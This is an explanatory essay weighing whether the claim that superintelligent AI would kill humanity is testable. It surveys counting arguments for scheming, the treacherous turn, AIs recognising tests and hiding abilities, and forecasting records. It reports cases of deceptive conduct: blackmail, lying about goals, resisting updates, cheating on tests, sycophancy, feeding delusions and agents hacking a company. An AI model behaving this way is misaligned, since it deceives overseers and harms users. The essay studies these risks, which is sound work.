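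Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines a version of the argument about "schemers", AIs that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer will do well only if it wants something quite specific, such as the coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, and would collect coins in training because that helps it gain power later. On this argument, there are "more" schemers that do well in training than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

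As with Yudkowsky's antipredictions, it is hard to decide how much weight each goal should get. For a gas, the motion of the molecules helps physicists decide how to weight the possible states. Molecules travel at hundreds of metres a second and collide constantly, so the gas soon loses any visible trace of how it started. Physicists give equal weight to equal volumes in the space of all positions and velocities, and the laws of motion preserve those volumes over time. Philosophers still argue about why this weighting works so well, but its predictions match measurements.

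Nobody has found a comparable rule for goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference. If we choose a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Choosing both ends at random on the circumference gives 1/3.
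- Choosing a random point along a radius, and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius, gives 1/2.
- Choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4.

Each method treats every possibility as equally likely, but the methods use different sets of possibilities. The question has no answer until someone describes the process that picks the chord. For example, if people scatter long straws over the circle from a height, the answer will be close to a half.

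A commenter objected that almost any reasonable way of weighting minds would give very little weight to those that value human happiness. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", which someone could attack in the same way. The commenter then made the count more concrete by considering every possible setting of the numbers inside an enormous neural network, and argued that only a tiny fraction of the settings that produce a superintelligence would produce a friendly one. The author replied that most conceivable DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution makes legged animals all the time because it doesn't pick sequences at random.

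Carlsmith had already raised this concern. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but that doesn't make it hard for a factory to build one. He imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If each training step could halve the range of remaining goals, a hundred steps favouring non-schemers would cancel out the imbalance, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. The 2^100 figure is invented, but the example shows how quickly selection can overcome such a large imbalance.

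Carlsmith also compares training to a man choosing a restaurant. If the area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is some reason to guess that he ate Chinese food. But if he prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Carlsmith therefore rejects the strict inference that training will probably produce a schemer because more of the possible AIs are schemers. He keeps what he calls a "hazy" version, which says that many different goals would lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids it. After weighing other considerations too, he put the chance of scheming at about 25% for an AI that is somewhat better than human, has coherent goals, understands its situation and is trained by standard methods.

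### Do networks fail as often as the count implies?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, also reject the hazy version. They point out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks should almost never work. A network can fit its training examples perfectly and still give wrong answers to everything else, an extreme form of overfitting, and there are far more ways to do this than to learn the right rule.

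Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of conceivable rules for assigning a sum to each pair is:

19,999^100,000,000

The number of possible rules has about 430 million digits. Even after the network has seen 992 correct sums, the number of rules that fit all of them still has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of those rules are useless on new pairs. Networks trained on this problem do learn to add pairs they haven't seen, although judging by the count alone, we would expect them to fail.

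Networks can represent the bad rules, as Belrose and Pope show with work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These networks lay close to the one that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of the new examples right. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that people should consider all possibilities equally probable when they have no reason to favour any. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AIs at perhaps 0.1% or less.

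Defenders of the argument, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, and many different settings of those numbers can implement the same rule. Far more settings implement a simple rule such as addition than an arbitrary list of answers, so someone counting settings would correctly predict that networks learn to add. The critics answered that the proper calculation uses the probabilities with which engineers draw a network's starting numbers, and that this is no longer an appeal to indifference. That seems right to me, and it also makes the argument more like the physics, where the probabilities come from a real process. But nobody has done the calculation for the goals of an advanced AI.

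Carlsmith answered the overfitting example by extending the Bob analogy. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and he went golfing last week. Counting venues would have wrongly predicted that he saw a film. That error is evidence about Bob's taste in leisure, but not much evidence about where he eats. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if whatever makes training avoid overfitting also makes it avoid schemers. That link isn't obvious, since a schemer pursues the same goal during and after training, and only its behaviour changes.

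This reply answers the charge that addition has refuted the hazy argument, but it also limits what the argument can show. If the count is such weak evidence about what training tends to produce, it can justify taking scheming seriously but not near-certainty. The commenter who defended counting in 2026 gave made-up numbers that support the same conclusion. A random superintelligent network might have one chance in 10^9999 of being friendly. Starting from a network that has already learned from human data might raise that to around 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. On those figures, the final estimate depends almost entirely on understanding training rather than on the original count.

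### What training leaves open

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the case for doom with creationist calculations that a working protein is too improbable to arise by chance. Those calculations ignore that evolution modifies things that already work. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar, so getting one from the other is much easier than making either from scratch. Gyges argues that AI developers likewise start from existing systems and human data. He also argues that MIRI's confidence in doom has always come from the size of the space of possible minds. In 2008, for example, Yudkowsky wrote that any generalisation about all minds describable in a trillion bits has two to the trillionth power chances to be false.

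That criticism works against anyone who treats an AI's goals as a random draw. It works less well against the newer explanation on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like red barns, bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks, and would most likely have a mixture of such drives. All of these produce a red barn in training, but they could produce very different behaviour once the AI is much smarter and can change its surroundings. This argument claims that training doesn't determine which drives the AI ends up with, so it doesn't require developers to pick minds at random. It still needs a reason to think that the combined drives will nearly always be fatal to humanity.

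*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues that a sufficiently smart AI that knows it is in training will try to score well whatever its final goal is. Rewarding high scores would then improve its abilities without favouring any particular final goal, leaving its goals free to drift, a little like molecules in a box.

This comes closer to supporting the comparison with a gas, because it describes a process that could spread goals out. But molecules fill the box only if they have time to spread and nothing holds them back. An AI is not smart enough to reason in this way when its training begins, and by the time it is, it may already have goals. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that AIs acquire human-like concepts early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape what they want. Evolution could not use the concept of genetic fitness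 to shape what humans want, because humans had no such concept until recently. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* notes that the vast majority of possible goals fall into its category of "other", but that for most of the specific goals in that category, it is hard to tell a plausible story of how an AI would come to have them.

Experiments can show some of what training does to goals, at least in simple systems. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter described a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to get the coin, when either goal would have fitted the training games. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of those games fixed this, even though astronomically many stranger goals would still have fitted them. Another commenter pointed out that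 an AI this simple was far from able to pretend to want the coin.

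## Why would good behaviour by today's AI not refute the claim?

Millions of people use AI every day, and it very rarely appears to try to harm them. Many critics count this as evidence against the extinction claim. Defenders reply that an AI with hostile aims would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win. They also say that people can correct an AI only while it is weak, so its behaviour then doesn't test how it would behave once nobody could stop it. And they think a chatbot's friendly manner is weak evidence about its aims, because companies train chatbots to sound friendly.

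### An AI that waits for its chance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for an AI's change from cooperative to hostile behaviour once it is strong enough to succeed. He was answering a proposal that developers keep a new AI in a closed environment, test it in simulations of real situations, and release it only after it has behaved well in enough of them. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, calls this proposal the empirical testing objection. Bostrom replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI with unfriendly goals would realise that behaving well was the way to get released, and would reveal its aims only when human opposition no longer mattered.

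He added that such an AI might hide some of its abilities so that nobody knew how close it was to being able to win. It might even accept being shut down if it expected its programmers to build a successor with similar goals.

All this requires an AI that has goals beyond the test, knows that people are testing it, and can keep up a pretence. A weak AI may lack some or all of these, so there could be a period when AIs have begun to deceive people but aren't yet good at it. Bostrom thought there might be such a moment, but that an AI could quickly learn to hide what it had realised. If this period lasts for years and covers many AIs, people should catch some clumsy attempts, and catching none would be evidence against the extinction claim.

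### Reasons that nobody can see

Danaher, a legal scholar who is sympathetic to worries about AI, thinks the treacherous turn resembles an argument that sceptical theists make about God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would presumably allow suffering only where some greater good required it. But some suffering, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, seems to serve no such purpose. Many philosophers infer that it probably serves none, and that God therefore probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reject this inference because they think people know so little about what is good, and about which goods depend on which evils, that God may well have reasons we can't see.

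Bostrom rejects a similar inference, that an AI which seems benevolent probably is. In both cases, the defender says that human minds are too limited to judge the purposes of a much greater mind.

This creates a problem for sceptical theists. Suppose one of them finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. Helping seems obviously right, but if terrible suffering may serve some unseen good, a sceptical theist has no reason to be confident that it is. Danaher argues that the treacherous turn raises a similar but narrower problem. If an AI can hide its intelligence, a dangerous one may already exist. He suggested in 2015 that Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might, for all anyone knew, be biding its time.

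One response is that this is absurd, so Bostrom's idea needs revising and people should keep testing AI carefully. The opposite response is that if Bostrom is right, people should be far more worried than he is and should stop all AI research. Danaher sees some reason to prefer the second. If God made everything, everything we observe is some evidence of his intentions, but we would see a confined AI only in an artificial setting.

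The dilemma is much less severe if we treat the evidence as a matter of degree. Watson could not carry out a plan it was unable to form, and in 2015 there was plenty of evidence that it could do little besides answer questions. The treacherous turn is a reason to trust good behaviour less as AIs become more capable, but it doesn't require people to suspect every machine equally or make good behaviour worthless as evidence.

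### How much a good result is worth

Suppose that an AI has a 10% chance of behaving badly in a test if the extinction claim is true, and a 1% chance if it is false. These numbers are invented, but they give the following likelihood ratios:

bad behaviour: 0.10 / 0.01 = 10

good behaviour: 0.90 / 0.99 ≈ 0.91

Someone who starts with even odds on the claim should raise its probability to about 91% after seeing bad behaviour and lower it to about 48% after seeing good behaviour. They should expect good behaviour 94.5% of the time, so the weighted average of the two updated probabilities is 50%, the same as the starting probability, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

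A defender of the claim can therefore consistently treat bad behaviour as strong evidence for it and good behaviour as weak evidence against it, but can't treat good behaviour as no evidence at all. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives a similar example, in which someone who is fairly sure of a universal law should expect the next observation to make them slightly surer.

If the tests were independent, about 24 good results would cancel out one bad one, and a hundred would turn even odds on the extinction claim into odds of about 1 to 14,000. By that calculation, a few weeks of ordinary chatbot use would have refuted the claim.

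But the results aren't independent, because a million conversations with one model all depend on the same training. In an extreme case, every model might either misbehave in every test or behave well in every test, with the 10% and 1% being the chances that a model is the misbehaving kind. One good result would show that it isn't, and the next 99 would add nothing, so the likelihood ratio would still be 0.91 after a hundred tests. An AI capable of a treacherous turn would be close to this extreme, since whatever led it to pretend in one conversation would lead it to pretend in the next. Real tests probably fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Good behaviour by a much more capable model, or by one that a different company trained in a different way, should be stronger evidence than another million chats with the same model.

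Good results are even less informative if the AI can recognise tests. S.K., who posted a point-by-point defence of Yudkowsky and Soares on LessWrong, says that the most advanced AIs probably know when people are testing them. Suppose that an AI with hostile aims recognises four out of five tests and behaves well in those. The chance of bad behaviour in a test if the claim is true then falls from 10% to 2%. If the chance when the claim is false stays at 1%, a good result has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, which is hardly any evidence against the claim.

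But the ratio for a bad result also falls, from 10 to 2. Another reason for caution about bad results is that an AI that recognises an artificial story may just act out the villain's part. So the ability to recognise tests makes both alarming and reassuring results harder to interpret.

The calculation depends on the 10% figure. Barnett and colleagues think that if Yudkowsky and Soares were right, we would expect to catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and we rarely if ever do. If the extinction claim implied a 50% chance of seeing such behaviour, a single good result would cut the odds of the claim almost in half. S.K. answers that no existing AI could take over or survive without people, so an AI with hostile aims would gain nothing by trying. That is a good reason to choose a lower figure. But if a defender of the claim lowers it to 1%, the same as for a harmless AI, good and bad behaviour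 become equally uninformative, and the defender can no longer cite misbehaviour by today's AI as support.

### Friendly words and strange behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehaviour by today's AIs. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on their book's website, they ask how to tell an AI that deeply wants to help from one with stranger drives that happen to produce helpful behaviour under ordinary conditions. Both AIs would be helpful in a typical conversation, so Yudkowsky and Soares think people should look at unusual ones.

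Asking the AI doesn't settle the matter, in their view, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it said that it was friendly. A language model that plays a sea captain doesn't become one. The AI would almost certainly talk this way whether or not it was friendly, so in Bayesian terms the likelihood ratio of friendly talk is close to 1. Another page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, argues that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, since many different sets of drives could lead to the same behaviour.

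Yudkowsky and Soares's best example of an AI acting against what it says is ChatGPT's treatment of people who are losing touch with reality. When asked, ChatGPT says it is wrong to encourage such a person's delusions, but it may encourage them itself several hours into a conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it may have trouble using its knowledge in that setting, rather than having some aim other than kindness. Either way, an AI that knows what friendly behaviour is may still not behave that way.

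They list six kinds of case that they think support their theory of "alien drives":

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail, lied about its goals and left itself secret notes.
- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic devised, nine out of ten models chose to let a person die, or at least acted out doing so, rather than accept an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks.
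- xAI's chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Various chatbots fed users' delusions, in some cases with psychosis or suicide following.

Anthropic's system cards, its reports on new models, add some qualifications to this list. The extracts that Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce show that an early version of Opus 4 readily took part in sabotage and deception when its instructions invited that kind of reasoning. In the released version, extreme actions such as blackmail were rare and difficult to produce, though more common than in earlier models. According to the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model "occasionally" wrote code to return whatever answers the tests expected, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say that it cheated "regularly".

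How hard the testers looked also matters. If they search thousands of situations for the worst behaviour, they will probably find something alarming whether or not the extinction claim is true. The misbehaviour of Grok and ChatGPT didn't depend on such a search, because it appeared in ordinary public use.

Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same six cases, which they think support a theory of human drives. They call all of the behaviour distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person who was wildly antisemitic. They add that most chatbots, like most people, aren't antisemitic. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that they favour making humans more intelligent. Barnett and colleagues argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, so would superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

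S.K. replies that almost no ordinary person would start role-playing as "MechaHitler" if told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Grok reportedly was. S.K. also points to GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT, which developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it online. Human drives would not be very reassuring either, since many ordinary Germans came to support the Nazis. Yudkowsky and Soares give other odd examples that are not among the six, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walling players of the video game Minecraft into a small box in an attempt to protect them.

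Companies train language models on vast amounts of human writing, so we would expect the models' failures to look human whatever drives they have. The human look of most of the six cases is therefore weaker evidence against alien drives than it seems, and the same is true of friendly talk. But this also weakens the case for alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory with the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice, and the six cases count heavily against that second theory. The cases are much less useful for distinguishing alien drives from drives that are roughly human but unreliable.

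AI sometimes behaves well in unusual situations, too. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* reports that Claude answered tricky ethical dilemmas much as a trustworthy person would. It also cites research in which models learned to follow instructions in a narrow domain and went on to follow them more generally. This is better evidence than politeness in ordinary chats, since strange drives ought to show up in unusual situations. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that the answers to the dilemmas still show only what Claude says, not what it would do.

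People can also disagree about what a serious incident shows. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI carried out hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames OpenAI for adding dangerous features to a common technology, removing restrictions and failing to contain the result. He compares this to putting experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will get through without crashing. On his account, reckless experiments would cause such incidents whether or not AI was on its way to superintelligence, so this one is hardly evidence for the extinction claim.

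### The colleague's cookies

Barnett and his co-authors, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founded the AI company Mechanize, and their November 2025 essay begins by noting that critics say their work endangers the world. Their main complaint is about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. The pair had written that an AI could play at being nice for many possible reasons, most of which would lead to disaster if a powerful AI pursued them. Barnett's group replies that anyone could say this about anything. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, and perhaps most of the possible motives for sharing cookies aren't generous. They think nobody should take the poison theory seriously without specific evidence of a plot, and that the same is true of the theory that today's AIs are secretly hostile.

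The cookie comparison is a good reply to anyone who merely counts possible motives. But people dismiss the poison theory because they have eaten many colleagues' cookies and know that poisoners are very rare, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligences. A colleague who wanted to poison the office could also do it today, so harmless cookies are some evidence of good intentions. An AI that couldn't take over if it tried hasn't had the same opportunity, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence. The comparison is therefore more persuasive the more an AI's motives resemble a colleague's, and the two sides disagree about how much they do.

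The charge that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" doesn't depend on the cookies. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares neither anticipated today's language models nor predicted that AIs this capable would be easy to make friendly, but still maintain that their theory fits the evidence. They compare the method to theology because, they say, it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning about all-powerful beings that don't exist. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, another critic guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares would believe the same thing if none of the six cases had happened. If so, the cases illustrate their belief without supporting it.

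Yudkowsky and Soares partly invite this criticism. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence" and say that lessons from them may not carry over to superintelligence, because AIs might modify themselves or a new method might replace today's. That could well be true, but it would make both the good behaviour and the six cases less informative.

That leaves the theory behind the claim, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain by comparing AI training to evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, but humans invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains very little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual training method for AI, adjusts every number in a neural network directly. They think this is more like how a person learns. Someone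 raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in that case training produces the intended values.

S.K. answers that people often break their culture's rules on sex outside marriage, though this shows only that such training sometimes fails. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gave the better reply that being able to adjust each number separately is irrelevant. Many different sets of values would fit the same training examples, as with the AI that learns to paint a barn red. Finer control helps developers correct the faults they can see, but they can't learn from it which set of values they have produced.

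### Before and after

The argument about the gap between "before" and "after" doesn't assume that any AI is lying. In the book's version, which Barnett and colleagues quote, an AI before the gap is not powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. After the gap, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it, on the first try.

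In an online supplement, which a commenter reproduces under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who is thinking of making a colleague, Bob, the dictator of their country. They could test him first as the mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the real job, so his good behaviour there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army. Even if he sincerely meant to be fair, he might change his mind once he had real power.

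Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers could learn something beforehand. With a good enough theory of how an AI thinks, researchers might read its mind, or build a simulation that put it in the same state as a real chance to take over would. But the simulation's accuracy would depend on the theory, which nobody could test fully until an AI had a real chance. The AI's mind might also have changed a lot by then.

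Barnett and colleagues question whether AI will go abruptly from powerless to all-powerful. Engineers made cars and planes safer by building them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Barnett and colleagues think developers have done the same with language models, and that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept finding and patching problems. They also expect a long middle period, and give Microsoft as an example of intermediate power, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't easily wipe out humanity either. AIs with a similar amount of power could resist control in some circumstances, and people could learn from what went wrong.

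Yudkowsky and Soares answer by comparing AI to dragons. They argue that if people try to enslave unfriendly dragons, it hardly matters how quickly the dragons grow up, because they will roast their owners once fully grown. Barnett and colleagues reply that since dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

In the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher (someone who works on giving AIs the aims their developers intend) says that the world will see many generations of an AI called Bob. One might do an intern's work, and later ones might manage teams, run a town and then govern a province. For a disaster to come as a surprise, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher accepts that this is logically possible but finds it very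 unlikely. He or she expects failures to grow in size along the way, so that any disaster would come only after people had missed many chances to prevent it.

A defender in the same discussion replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap, because at some point failures start killing the people who would have learned from them. Developers might improve their monitoring each time they caught a scheming AI, but the monitoring's final test would come only when an AI could take over, and they couldn't try again if it failed. Another participant compared this to a football team that has trained but never played a match. The researcher answered that there will be no single match day, because companies are already using AI in the real world and giving it more to do each year.

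The reply about many Bobs is convincing for failures that come from carelessness or odd habits, which should appear at every level of power. It is less convincing for an AI that has no reason to act until it can win. One critic argues that a machine that works in America usually works in Australia, so a change of setting doesn't by itself make failure likely. Defenders of the claim answer that the change from weak to powerful matters more because only a powerful AI has something to gain by turning on people. The strength of that answer depends on whether the AI's aims conflict with people's.

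Even a disaster might not settle whether the claim is true. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence wouldn't fail in a way that warned people, so any AI disaster that people survived would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Critics could then say that people had learned from the disaster and fixed the problem, as they do with other technologies.

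### Evidence has to be able to count both ways

The researcher in that discussion asked whether any evidence from current AIs would change the defenders' expectations. One commenter named two results, either of which would substantially shift their expectations, though probably not their overall view. The first was for AIs to score close to zero failures on tests of safety problems within their abilities, without refusing reasonable requests, deleting people's code, lying in their reasoning or driving anyone into psychosis. The second was for researchers to understand everything that goes on inside GPT-2 Small, a very small language model by current standards. This answer is reasonable because it names in advance results that would count against the claim. Someone else warned that people who aim for zero failures may mistake lower failure rates for progress.

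The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued during the May 2024 dispute over MIRI's communications strategy that such an answer must always exist. He said MIRI's researchers seemed to have become more confident in their theory over the years. If evidence was the reason, they must have seen something that was more likely if the theory was true than if it was false. By conservation of expected evidence, they could also have seen something that would have made them less confident. Turner concluded that the theory had been falsifiable all along, and complained that people sympathetic to MIRI tended to deny this.

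One reply was that people can learn things without making observations, as a mathematician does when proving a theorem just by thinking. This is a fair objection to the idea that growing confidence must always come from evidence about AI. But similar reasoning applies to thinking. If finding a proof would make a mathematician more confident in a theorem, a serious search that fails should make them at least slightly less confident.

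Another person who replied to Turner said that their views had changed because other researchers kept giving bad reasons for optimism and didn't seem to notice the flaws in their plans. They therefore predicted that the field would continue to have no clear theory of alignment. This accepts Turner's point, since the prediction would be proved wrong if someone produced such a theory. But the prediction is about the work of people who study AI, so a chatbot's good behaviour isn't evidence for or against it.

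## What has the theory predicted so far, and how did those predictions fare?

During the May 2024 argument over MIRI's communications strategy, Matthew Barnett asked for more than a claim that could be refuted in principle. He said that if a theory justifies great confidence about how humanity will end, its supporters should almost certainly be able to use it to predict something new about the years before, which others could then check. He knew of no major prediction about AI that MIRI had made in twenty years that evidence later confirmed. By his account, Yudkowsky answered that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. This is true of an ice cube in hot water, but anyone who understands why it will melt can also predict that it will shrink first.

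One person who replied to Barnett predicted that companies would build a fairly safe AI that could do many office jobs before anyone built a deadly one. But they doubted that being right would make anyone take the danger more seriously. They had a point, because people who expect AI to stay safe would predict the same thing.

### Testable against which rival?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led the AI 2027 forecast, thinks critics misuse the word "unfalsifiable" in cases like this. In his view, falsifiability is a relation between two theories, so calling the doom theory unfalsifiable can only mean that it predicts the same observations as some rival, which makes the rival equally unfalsifiable. If the two theories make the same predictions until it is too late to act, that is unfortunate for humanity but is no reason to prefer the optimistic one. People may still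 prefer it on other grounds, but they can't expect new observations to settle the matter in time.

Martin Randall, another participant, answered with counterexamples. He compared the theory that Jesus will come again with the theory that he won't. Jesus's return tomorrow would refute the second theory, but his absence would refute neither. So over any finite period only the denial is falsifiable, and the relation isn't symmetric. Randall also imagined three theories, which imply that the sky is green, that it is not green, and that it could be either. Looking up can refute either of the first two but never the third.

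Kokotajlo replied that someone who expects Jesus to return must give some probability to his returning tomorrow, so each day without him is slight evidence against the theory. If a believer puts the chance at one in 10,000 for any given day, ten years without his return would cut the odds that the theory is true by about 30%. But a believer who names no date can make the daily chance as small as they like, which makes each day without him weaker evidence.

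Randall is right about the standard meaning of "unfalsifiable", which is Popper's. He would call two theories with identical predictions "indistinguishable", which is clearer. Kokotajlo is right that the strength of evidence depends on the likelihood ratio. He also pointed out that a theory which allows any colour of sky can still lose ground to a more specific rival that turns out to be right. If the theory gives ten colours an equal chance and the rival predicts only blue, a blue sky favours the rival by ten to one.

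Kokotajlo thinks talk of falsifiability is useful for judging people, because fortune-tellers avoid predictions that could embarrass them, while good forecasters look for disagreements and bet on them. He rates MIRI above the average intellectual in this respect but below some others who work on AI risk, and he thinks he and Barnett both have more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. But Kokotajlo describes his views as similar to MIRI's, only less extreme. He puts the chance of literal extinction below 50% and the chance of something comparably bad above 50%. This suggests that people who hold roughly MIRI's theory can make predictions, although predictions about the speed of AI progress may not test the claim that AI will kill everyone.

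### What AI would be able to do

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sort predictions about AI into four types:

- timelines and outcomes, which give dates for particular milestones
- scenarios, which say what will follow if certain conditions hold
- plans, which say that a certain method will achieve a goal
- issues and metastatements, which describe problems that AI faces or raises, or make claims about the whole field.

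The extinction claim is a scenario, meaning a prediction of what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence. Armstrong and colleagues advise judging a prediction as its author originally wrote it and ignoring later clarifications. This advice matters for the earliest item in MIRI's record, which MIRI's supporters can easily remember as bolder than it was.

MIRI's 2007 blog post *The Power of Intelligence* argues that people underrate intelligence because they think of it as book learning. It ridicules the idea that an AI would need a robot body to do anything interesting over the internet, or that it would have trouble getting money. It then imagines someone promising a visit to Mars, a grand unified theory of physics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and cures for obesity, cancer, ageing and stupidity. It accepts that such a promise sounds wrong, but blames this on a failure of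 imagination.

Randall looked for predictions in this post and thought they had aged very well, but that they had never been at risk of being proved wrong. For example, if Claude had turned out in 2025 to have no charisma, it would still have been possible for some AI to be charismatic. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the list is a metastatement about what intelligence can do, and it gives no dates.

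One item on the list has now happened. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

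Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this result in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". MIRI had listed it, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on the hypothesis. But MIRI used the proof to illustrate how much intelligence can do, and Bostrom used it to illustrate a harmless goal that an AI might pursue destructively. Neither gave a date or explained what a proof would reveal about an AI's aims. Miners trusted canaries because they knew that the gas that killed the bird would soon kill them, but nobody has comparable experience linking proofs to dangerous AI.

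The proof is good evidence against the view that machines would never do deep mathematics. It doesn't help decide between Yudkowsky and Barnett, who both expect very capable AI but disagree about whether it will kill everyone. The extinction claim is about what happens *if* someone builds a superintelligence, so evidence that one is close makes the question more urgent but doesn't make extinction a more likely result of building it. A superintelligence may not even be that close, since, as Williams points out, the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and coding.

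### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky has also made a dated forecast with a probability. In November 2021 he was arguing about the future of AI with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI to arrive more gradually than Yudkowsky does. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school pupils, in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

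In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, which the IMO's president confirmed. Christiano accepted that the event had happened. He had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and the 2025 result didn't count against that forecast. According to Willison, the systems from Google and OpenAI both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6.

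Treating the two men as rival hypotheses gives these likelihood ratios in Yudkowsky's favour:

an AI wins gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2

no AI wins gold: 0.84 / 0.92 ≈ 0.91

So someone who had trusted both equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, if this were the only evidence and both had forecast with care. One commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more sensible, because neither had spent much effort on the question. Christiano agreed that a very small update could be reasonable. Yudkowsky had also expected the AI to fail, though less confidently than Christiano. Others gave it better odds, including a commenter on Christiano's post who put the chance of success at 30%.

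Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal would be evidence about the speed of AI progress and might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump in AI abilities, from 30% to 50%. But he called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, with little bearing on deeper questions about intelligence. The two had looked for a claim that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could stake something on a surprising prediction, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world.

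### How it would arrive

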